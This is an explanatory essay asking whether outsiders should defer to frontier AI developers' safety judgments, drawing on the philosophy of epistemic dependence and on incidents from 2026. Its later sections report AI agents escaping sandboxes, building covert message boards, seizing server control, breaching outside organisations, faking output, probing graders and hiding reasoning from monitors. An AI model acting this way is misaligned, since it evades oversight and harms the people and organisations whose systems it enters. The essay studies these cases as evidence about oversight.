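# Should outsiders defer to AI developers' safety judgments because developers know more?

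## The argument for deferring to developers

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Their staff, and almost nobody else, can see unreleased models, internal test results, training data and methods, and logs of what went wrong. The companies also publish conclusions about how dangerous their systems are. One view is that outsiders should accept these conclusions because the companies know more. Philosophers have long debated the general form of this argument, mostly using doctors and scientists as examples.

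In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, posed a "very low" risk of causing a catastrophe through automated research. The worry is that AI systems could take over research and development, above all in AI itself, and speed it up so much that the global balance of power shifts or people lose control of the systems. Anthropic reasoned that the risk is very low for now because the model cannot yet do that work.

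Anthropic offered five pieces of evidence. The model solved an average of 21.24 of the 45 problems in the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems. It scored near the maximum on most tasks in an internal suite of machine-learning problems. It scored 0.613 on a second internal suite, where a score below 0.6 would have led Anthropic to rule out equivalence with an entry-level researcher. None of the 16 technical staff who answered a survey thought it more likely than not that better tooling could turn the model into a replacement for such a researcher within three months. Anthropic also estimated from plots of past progress that the pace had been fairly steady, but said it had low confidence in this estimate.

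An outsider can run only the first of these tests. For the rest, a reader gets a score or a summary and cannot see the tasks, the plots or what the sixteen people wrote. Anthropic also redacted an entire appendix, including its title, and cut text from the public version of a separate report on sabotage by the same model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw additional non-public material and judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Most readers have neither that material nor METR's experience.

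External evaluators, such as METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute, test models or review developers' evidence. Legislators, regulators, academics, investors and the public are further removed from developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that these people live with the benefits and risks of systems they can hardly scrutinize. Most of what they know about the risks has come from the companies, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* noted in November 2026.

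Much of it comes in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. A risk report gives the developer's argument about the danger its models pose. Anthropic plans one every three to six months, covering all its models, including those it runs only internally. Both documents rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will take more precautions. For example, in one trial Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others using Claude with its safeguards off. Anthropic set the threshold at 2.8 times the internet-only score, and participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high. Although this was below the threshold, Anthropic still had to judge whether the model needed stronger protections, and it applied them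 because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need.

### What deference is

Deferring to someone means adopting their judgment because it is theirs, without assessing the evidence oneself. Deference can be full or partial. Someone who defers partially moves some of the way towards the developer's view, though how far to move is a separate dispute.

Deferring to developers means accepting their judgment of the risk, which is different from trusting their honesty, following their rules or letting them decide. An outsider may be sure that Anthropic's staff sincerely think the risk is very low, and still think they are mistaken. A contractor can follow a developer's security rules while thinking them pointless. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, as NDTV reports, so the companies make many safety decisions whether or not anyone else accepts their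 estimates. A regulator could accept a developer's estimate in full and still forbid the release.

That last case is possible because how large a risk is and whether to take it are separate questions. Anthropic gave a view on both. It rated each danger, then concluded that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test", and the benefit it named was that they keep the company in a position to do a number of potentially useful things. Private data are directly relevant to the size of the risk, since test results are evidence of what a model can do. They also help a little in estimating the benefits, since Anthropic knows better than anyone how many scientists use its tools. But internal tests don't measure how much danger other people ought to bear, or for whose benefit, and an engineer with full access has no more authority to decide that than those people do.

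### The argument

On the size of the risk alone, the argument for deferring runs as follows:

1. Developers hold relevant evidence that others lack.
2. People with more evidence judge better.
3. Developers report what they conclude.
4. Outsiders cannot get the evidence or check it.
5. So outsiders should adopt developers' judgments.

If developers have more evidence and judge better because of it, their private opinion is the best one available. But outsiders hear only what developers publish, so the argument needs the premise that published statements accurately report that opinion. It also needs the premise that outsiders cannot check the statements themselves, because if they could, checking would be more sensible than deferring.

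Developers' information advantage may be modest. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders guess that inside information would give a well-connected outside researcher about two and a half months of foresight. The obstacles to outside checking look more solid. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside scrutiny, agree that many of the details are legitimately confidential and add that interpreting them takes expertise. Demanding that developers publish everything would therefore not defeat the argument for deferring to them.

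Anthropic comes close to claiming that outsiders should defer to its safety judgments. In its February report, it lists advising policymakers among the benefits of staying at the frontier, and says that building and working with the most capable models gives it "credibility on these topics beyond what we would have (and deserve) otherwise". The topics include the risks of AI and export controls, and judgments about export controls depend a good deal on what people want as well as what they know.

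If the argument gives outsiders a reason to accept a developer's judgment that a risk is "very low", it gives them the same reason to accept a developer's warning that a risk is high.

### Hardwig on relying on other people's evidence

The best support for the argument comes from a philosophy paper that is not about AI, Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig began by noting that he believed smoking causes lung cancer and relativity physics is correct, but had not gathered the evidence for either. He doubted that he ever could for relativity, given how he had done in freshman calculus.

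In Hardwig's argument, A has evidence for a proposition p, while B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig held that B then has good reasons to believe p as well, because B has reasons to think that A has carried out the inquiry that p calls for. He argued that this holds even if B could not carry out the inquiry or assess its results, and might not understand them. Someone who tried to think everything through alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs, so he concluded that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself.

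Anthropic concluded in a report that Claude Opus 4.6 cannot yet automate AI research. A reader of the report knows that the company has the model, tested it and surveyed its own technical staff about it. The reader has only a table and a few paragraphs, so trusting a hunch over Anthropic's conclusion would mean preferring an opinion based on less evidence.

The argument doesn't even require developers to be experts. In Hardwig's simplest example, a service-station attendant checks the oil and says it is fine, and the driver believes him because he looked.

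Experts also depend on one another. Hardwig described a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams measured about 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. Something similar is presumably true inside frontier developers, which compartmentalize some information, as Buck and Anders mention. An executive who approves a risk report relies on test teams much as the public relies on the executive.

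Hardwig provocatively insisted that B has no evidence for p at all. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi 2007) replies to that claim. Later philosophers have tended to use "evidence" more broadly, so that a reliable person's saying p is itself evidence for p. The difference matters little here, since Hardwig himself remarked that most of his argument holds if B's reasons depend on A's. It follows that an outsider's borrowed belief can be no better founded than the developer's own.

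One limit on applying the argument to AI developers is that Hardwig restricted it to propositions for which there is evidence. His list of beliefs taken from others includes one that does not fit this restriction easily, that nuclear power plants are not safe "(enough)". An engineer can find out how often a valve fails, but deciding whether a plant is safe enough also requires a judgment about how much risk people should accept.

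Hardwig's layman usually lacks both the evidence and the skill to weigh it, whereas many outsiders to AI companies lack only the evidence. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) quotes the philosopher Grundmann, who holds that a person can be better placed to judge through a larger body of evidence or, independently, through better reasoning. A patient who obtains his chart still lacks a doctor's training, but a university researcher may already reason about a test suite as well as anyone at Anthropic. The developer's advantage over her rests on access, and much of it would disappear if the company opened its files.

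Hardwig's own exceptions are the most serious limit. He allowed a layman to refuse deference if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake, is covering for colleagues, or is giving in to pressure from them. He thought such failings matter less among experts, because peers can test a biased colleague's arguments and will find him out. Physicists can do that, and one of the 99 authors expected another group to improve on their measurement within three years. When a company keeps its data secret, peers outside it can't test its claims, so a layman who defers has lost the protection that made deferring to physicists reasonable.

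### Goldman's five tests

Hardwig's B needs good reasons to think well of A, and Hardwig said rather little about where to find them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, tried to fill the gap. He thought that Hardwig had made the layperson's trust look blind, and he asked what a novice could learn about experts while remaining a novice. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later challenge to this approach, puts the choice plainly: one can assess the issue, or one can assess the people who speak about it. Goldman assessed the people. He listed five kinds of evidence:

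- the arguments that the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Outsiders can look up an expert's credentials and interests just as easily when the expert's data are secret. The other tests require access to the data, or time. Goldman also had in mind a novice who hears two experts contradict each other, but when data are secret, often only one party has seen them.

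Goldman called a statement esoteric if a novice cannot check it and exoteric if he can. In his examples, novices mostly cannot check a statement because they lack training, but secrecy makes the contents of an internal test suite esoteric to everyone outside, including professors. Goldman also noted that a novice who cannot follow an argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other has no reply. This is misleading when the data is secret, since a critic may have no reply simply because she has not seen the test. Outsiders can still ask whether the disclosed premises support the conclusion. Any reader of the February report could see that a score of 0.613 had passed the 0.6 threshold, so this suite no longer ruled anything out and the conclusion depended more on the survey and on staff judgment. Anthropic conceded this, writing that the point was getting harder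 to demonstrate with concrete evaluations.

**Agreement.** A second expert's agreement counts only if that expert was more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman showed this with Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim that the risk is very low, and let X and Y both believe H. Their joint belief multiplies the odds on H by

[P(X believes H | H) ÷ P(X believes H | not-H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not-H)]

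If Y follows X just as often when H is false as when it is true, the second bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing, however reliable X may be. In an invented example, a developer's test team would report "very low" 90% of the time if that were true and 45% of the time if it were false, so its report doubles the odds. If a hundred commentators who have read only the report repeat it, the odds don't change any further. But suppose a reviewer goes through the files and would concur 90% of the time when the team is right and 60% when it is wrong. That reviewer's agreement raises the factor from two to three. Under secrecy, then, the only people whose agreement adds evidence are those who have seen something for themselves, namely the team's colleagues, who share its employer, and the few evaluators with access.

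An appraisal of a developer's safety judgments by someone who has seen the results would be worth more than the researchers' credentials. Credentials are easy to check, but the researchers' competence was hardly in doubt, and credentials don't show whether they read these particular results correctly. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's, with the stated aim of narrowing the gap between the evaluators' understanding and the company's.

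Goldman thought an expert's interests were among the easiest things for a novice to discover, and secrecy about data does not hide them. He cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the papers with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Frontier developers openly sell the systems they assess, and NDTV reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was about to offer shares to the public in what could be the largest such sale ever. An interest is a reason to give a statement less weight, but it does not show that the statement is false. Knowing about an interest also helps a novice most when only one of two rival experts has it. Goldman worried more about biases that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating its findings to outsiders when funding is at stake, because novices have trouble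 seeing them.

Goldman thinks experts' track records may be a novice's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. For example, astronomers can now predict a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, and anyone there on the day will be able to see whether they were right. Outsiders can check some developers' claims this way, such as a claim that a safeguard will withstand attack, but they mostly can't check a claim that catastrophe is very unlikely. If the true chance of catastrophe over some period was one in a thousand, the period would pass without one 99.9% of the time, and if it was one in twenty, 95% of the time. A period without catastrophe therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.05. Revised risk ratings are also hard to score. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters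 off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from models that act on goals nobody intended, from very low to low. An outsider cannot tell from this change alone whether the February rating was a mistake or the models had since become more dangerous.

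## What developers know that outsiders do not

The argument for deferring to developers starts from the premise that they have relevant evidence that outsiders lack. Hardly anybody disputes this, but the evidence varies in how long it stays private and which safety questions it bears on. Some of it becomes public within a month and some never does, and a fact that matters for one safety question may be irrelevant to another.

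### Five kinds of private knowledge

A model can do harm before it is released to the public. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) describes three ways. Someone could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Employees could misuse it. Or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended while working inside the company, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. People who know only the released models lack direct evidence about any of these risks. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that the newest models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring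 them.

Developers usually keep a new model private for weeks or months, though outsiders sometimes spot one early. Kiến Thức's *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới* reports that in late October 2026 some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed an entry for "gpt-6.2-astra" on their usage pages. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Such clues are unreliable, and outsiders learn little more than a name from a genuine one. Around the same time, a set of fake files circulated as a snapshot of Anthropic's next Mythos model in training, and anyone could regenerate the numbers in them from the file names.

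Developers run internal evaluations to assess what a model can do and whether it has reached a capability threshold. They usually publish the main scores in a system card or risk report, but may never release the test questions and full transcripts. It is even harder for outsiders to find out about tests that broke, gave an unclear result or were left out of the reports. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Amodei (2026), conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singled out that line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. A reader who sees four reassuring results can't tell whether the company ran only those four tests or many more.

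Knowing a model's training data and methods helps in judging whether it has picked up goals its developers did not intend. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks the most important thing employees know and he doesn't is how companies train models to behave well, what problems come up and how staff deal with them. For example, little is public about how developers carry out character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, or how they combine safety training with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Shlegeris would also like to know whether training puts pressure on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which overseers read for signs of trouble. If training that targets the final answer also changes the reasoning, the reasoning could come to look harmless when the model's plans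 are not, and judging how likely that is requires knowledge of the training.

Methods that make models stronger tend to leak. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, rivals can train their own models on a leading model's output, read blog posts, benefit from spying or pick up ideas shared at San Francisco house parties. The piece estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the leaders. Competitors have less reason to copy the details of safety training, so those details could stay private for longer.

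Incident logs help show how often models misbehave in practice and whether safeguards work. A company can announce an incident quickly and still never release the log. Unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports, citing a document OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an internal research model broke through its network isolation. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Without the records, an outsider can't tell whether these were mostly trivial settings problems or included several near-disasters.

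How a company behaves under pressure helps predict whether it will act on a bad test result. Shlegeris wants to know how people react to evidence of misalignment (evidence that a model is pursuing unintended goals). He says this is hard to judge from outside and hard to generalize from one company to the next, but not secret. Still, it tends to stay private until someone talks. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which would not appear in a system card.

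Even when a developer announces a decision, outsiders can lack this kind of information. Anthropic said on 30 November 2026 that it had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. The blogger accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. But an employee would also know whether anyone had expected to meet the November date.

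### What inside access is worth

In May 2026 Shlegeris tried to measure the advantage in months. He imagined a crystal ball that would show him now everything he would otherwise know by some later date. He then asked how far ahead it would have to see to be worth as much to him as the private information he would normally get as an employee of a frontier developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. His answer was 2.5 months, if he cared only about learning things that help AI go well. The company staff he had asked gave a similar median, but he hadn't surveyed them formally and hoped that someone would.

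This number, n, can be much lower than the number of months a company keeps a secret, because the crystal ball shows news from the whole field while the job gives access to only one company. Suppose that four companies each produce a quarter of the useful news and keep it quiet for eight months. An employee of one of them gets eight months of that company's news early, which is as much news as the ball would show in two months.

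Developers sometimes know what a model can do months before outsiders learn of it. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and Shlegeris would have liked to know during that time that the model was more intelligent than people might have expected. OpenAI kept o1, an early model trained to reason at length, secret for about ten months. The work existed under the name Q* by November 2023, and o1 came out in September 2024. Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos sooner, about a month after it began using the model internally, and had no plans to release the model at that point.

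Shlegeris thought that by May 2026 competition had pushed companies to release most models soon after training and testing them, so employees no longer learned about new capabilities much earlier than anyone else. Mythos was an exception because Anthropic was holding it back, but outside researchers could still get some idea of what it could do from the published results. He also thought companies had few technical secrets that mattered for safety. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, were not far behind closed ones, and outsiders could learn a good deal about training from them. As far as he could tell, no publicly known change to language model architecture since GPT-1 mattered for understanding alignment.

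He names some exceptions, which had become public by the time he wrote. One is the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to split computing power between the size of a model and the amount of training data. Anthropic and OpenAI knew these laws before DeepMind published them, and knowing them would have helped outsiders forecast progress. Some employees told him that private information had moderately changed their views on the risk from misaligned models, while others said it had made little difference.

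His point about open-weight models is weaker than it looks, as he partly concedes in a footnote. Their makers have probably trained them on the output of closed models, so they can score about as well as closed models even when their makers' methods are further behind. The estimate also deliberately excludes the advantage of doing research with the newest models. An employee can run a new experiment or ask the colleague who ran the last one, while a crystal ball shows only the answers to questions that other people thought to ask.

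A bigger problem with using the figure to decide whether to defer is that it averages over everything that might help AI go well, while an outsider usually wants to know about something narrower. However small the average advantage may be, an outsider has almost no direct evidence about whether a particular unreleased model is safe to run inside Anthropic until the company provides some. On whether advanced AI is likely to end badly, most of the evidence that Shlegeris considers important is public, and an employee may be ahead by less than 2.5 months. So the information advantage supports deference best on narrow questions about a company's own systems.

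Shlegeris also warns that he isn't very sure of the number and that he is an unusually well-connected outsider. He talks to researchers at frontier developers all the time, hears rumours, and occasionally receives what seems to be a leak. Because he already learns some of what insiders know this way, his estimate of what a job would add is lower.

For a regulator who relies on published documents, the figure would also include the delay between rumours and publication. If that delay is two or three months, which is only a guess, the total would be about five months. Some officials have other sources. California's SB-53 requires companies to report every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the risks from models they use internally, so someone in that office may know things that Shlegeris doesn't. A journalist with two dozen inside sources, like Mills, may know more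 than Shlegeris about disputes among staff and less about test results. For a legislator or reporter without such contacts, the figure is probably well above 2.5 months. Part of that person's disadvantage would be a lack of training, which access to the company wouldn't fix.

### What insiders miss

When people say that a developer knows something, often only a few of its staff do. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee is more than halfway between an outsider like him and the chief executive in how much they know, but the remaining gap can still be large. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it worked most closely with two employees. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR believed that these two had more context on measuring the speed-up than anyone else at the company. An Anthropic engineer who works on something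 else would have to take their word for much of it, as Hardwig's physicists took one another's.

Employees also know much less about other companies than about their own. Shlegeris often hears gossip about one developer from friends at another, but it isn't always right. He has heard that OpenAI was secretive about using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, while wrongly assuming that its competitors already knew. Even someone who had read every file at OpenAI could have made the same mistake. This matters for claims about the industry, such as that rivals would overtake a company if it paused. The company has good evidence about its own progress but may be guessing about its rivals' progress.

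Companies don't learn how people will respond to a model just by having it early, either. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who worked on it. DeepSeek v3, an open-weight Chinese model, was much better than most people expected, including employees of American developers.

On some matters outsiders have better evidence. A developer can log what a user asked and what the model answered, but the user finds out whether the code worked or the medical advice was wrong. Large numbers of users also try things that no tester thought of. The wider effects of AI show up in data that developers don't control. For example, when Patel (2026) writes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that AI has not yet automated any white-collar jobs from end to end, he links to Yale's tracking of the labour market.

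Outsiders can also compare companies. According to METR's *Featured Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all given METR access to models, so its staff can compare different developers' systems in a way that few of those developers' employees could. Some comparisons need no special access. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about how their own staff use AI. He found that the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than well-known forecasts had implied. He made little or no use of Anthropic's figures because the company had not released data of the same detail and quality.

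### If companies keep their best models to themselves

Shlegeris expected competition to shrink developers' information advantage in the near term, but thought the advantage might then grow a great deal. If one company's AI sped up its research so much that the company was sure of its lead, it would be under less pressure to release anything and could keep its best models for building better ones. Companies may also sell more finished products, such as coding agents, which reveal less about the model underneath. He worries that gossip could stop when information matters most, and that the public might get a say only after companies had made irreversible decisions. New regulation or demands from employees could instead reduce the advantage, especially after a visible accident.

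Patel reached a similar forecast in December 2026 by looking at what a release requires. The company has to build safeguards and interfaces, make arrangements with cloud providers and deal with lawyers. It also has to train the model for tasks that its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides or making animated videos. All of this delays a company racing to build the next model. If each release threatens more jobs, it may also provoke the public or the government. The company gets some revenue in return, but Patel thinks this will look small next to what it could earn by reaching superintelligence first. Competitors may also copy a released model. ChinaTalk reasons that if American developers held their models back for another six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from.

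These incentives are not all in place yet. Anthropic and OpenAI still sell access to their models, and withholding one can set a company back. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk" of its lead by keeping Mythos back from February to June 2026. OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models in the week before Mills's article appeared. Her sources described a debate in both companies about reserving future models for internal use, but Exame notes that neither company had announced such a policy.

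Even if the delay stayed the same, outsiders would miss more progress during it than they used to. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the models progress as much in 2.5 months as they used to in 4.75.

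The most precise public figures on the gap in late 2026 concern Anthropic. In early November it had three recent unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Their training finished in July, August–September and September–October. Anthropic combines many benchmark results into an index called AECI. *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (凤凰网, 2026) gives Model 4's score as 178.6, compared with 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1, both already released. Model 4 was 4.1 points ahead of Opus 5.5, about twice the difference between the two released models.

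That lead was not unusually large. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, compared Anthropic's best internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026 and found an average gap of about five points. On this measure, the gap had not widened by the autumn. Mills's sources nevertheless described the unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the released ones. They may have been thinking of newer models, OpenAI's models, or abilities that the index measures poorly. They were also anonymous, and "far more powerful" is imprecise. The evidence available to outsiders suggests a gap of some importance, but it doesn't yet show the steep widening that Shlegeris and Patel expect.

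Even a modest gap in knowledge can change how the evidence looks. According to Zvi, Anthropic had estimated in a system card that progress was running at about 1.7 times its old pace, and adding the newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. The increase was small, but the unreleased models made it hard to argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old rate. Someone who looked only at the public models could have argued that.

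METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the reasons for the acceleration are less visible to outsiders than its size. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that it's difficult for outsiders to get a strong sense of how fast progress is accelerating because most research happens inside the companies.

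One proposal would limit how much more developers know than outsiders. Amodei wants a law that makes developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable new model to help build its successor. The wait alone would not let the public try the model, and Patel would also require the developer to release it to the public for at least 90 days first. Some insiders think the best models are too dangerous to release at all. Patel replies that such models are also too dangerous to use for building their successors.

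## Holding the records and knowing what they say

A company can hold a record that nobody there has read, so having relevant evidence does not mean that developers know what it shows. Hardwig's service-station attendant needed to look at the oil, not just own a dipstick. For a developer to know something from its records, the records have to exist, someone has to read them, and the people who make the safety judgment have to understand them.

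Four incidents from 2026 show how much time can pass between these steps. In July, OpenAI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Another OpenAI agent had reached non-public Medicare files in Australia in June, according to the reported dates. In tests dating back to April, Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations. In September, after a press report, Google confirmed an incident in one of its May tests. The table also includes a fourth breach by a Claude model, which Anthropic found later. Where a date gives only the month, the delay is a range.

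| Incident | Happened | Developer understood | Outsiders told | First to notice | Delay before understanding | Further delay before telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face | 7–9 days | 1 day |
| Medicare files (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | 10 September (government) | OpenAI, before the government | 44–74 days | 10–40 days |
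| Three breaches (Anthropic) | From April | Late July | 30 July | Anthropic, in at least two cases | About 3–4 months for the earliest | Days |
| Fourth breach (Anthropic) | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic, apparently | 6–8 months | 9–39 days |
| Test incident (Google) | May | Unclear | September | Unclear | 3–5 months for both delays together | |

### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had weeks of warning before the attack on Hugging Face. Its August technical report describes an internal server that supplied its agents with software packages. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and other agents soon began using the server as a message board, which OpenAI had not intended. By 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access, so somebody had read the record about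 six weeks before the attack.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The server failed under the agents' activity on 4 July, and the next day staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, added restrictions and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

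OpenAI writes that in early July the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Staff had seen the board at least twice by then, so their knowledge of it had not reached those leaders.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. "Missed" doesn't fit the June alert very well, because staff found the right record and correctly worked out what the agents were doing, but judged that it could go on. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The signs do look clearer now than they did then, because OpenAI knew of no earlier case of a group of agents mounting an unauthorized attack. But this means the company had the data and lacked the experience to interpret it.

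The delay also affected the models. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack during the weeks when agents could use the message board. After OpenAI closed off the old board, agents running that model built a new one.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, even though OpenAI already held the logs of its own agents carrying out the attack.

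On 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own systems, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. It found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and when it contacted Hugging Face about them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. So OpenAI worked out what its logs meant by comparing its findings with Hugging Face's. If an outsider had asked OpenAI on 15 July whether its test agents were contained, the company would presumably have sincerely given a false answer.

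### Anthropic's two searches

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible, which led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three breaches. Anthropic had told the models being tested that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the machines online. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests, knew of the mistake until the July review. CyberScoop reports that two of the three organizations had not detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them.

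Without the developer's records, probably no one would have found out about these two cases. But the earliest records went unread for about three months, and Anthropic went back to them because of something that happened at another company.

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a January breach by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had searched the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but had mistakenly left out one set. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

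Anthropic assessed this model's risks in February, in its Risk Report and in a separate report on sabotage. It could not have considered the January breach in either, because it did not learn of the breach until August. The breach has little to do with whether the model can automate AI research, so the "very low" rating for that risk might well have stayed the same. It is more relevant to the sabotage report, which was about whether the model acts against people's wishes. An outsider who deferred to that report would have assumed, wrongly in this case, that Anthropic had considered what its own records showed about the model.

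Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is much better evidence than the July result, though the two findings are worded similarly. When a developer says it has found no further cases, an outsider learns little without knowing how many records it searched, how it chose them, and who or what read them.

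### More than anyone can read

Another AI model now often reads the records. OpenAI brought in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to study the Hugging Face attack, and they spent six days at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. The researchers had around 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and too little time to read them themselves. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model, do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI.

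They found its reading unreliable. One copy overlooked a large amount of data, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another summarized an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the agent had been deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it lied to them about some of what it read.

Even careful reading can leave a record's meaning unclear. "PHASEONE" appeared all over the message board, and the researchers first thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

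At least 96 of the transcripts contained output that agents had faked, though every case the researchers found was a small and obvious test. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed to fake output had affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless the two reports refer to different logs.

The reports also differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to the test tasks, or trying to steal them. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the required answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got them. A developer that accepts OpenAI's account might concentrate on hiding the answers, which would do little good if Wijk and colleagues are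 right. OpenAI held all the logs and had discussed them with the researchers, but still published a different explanation on the same day.

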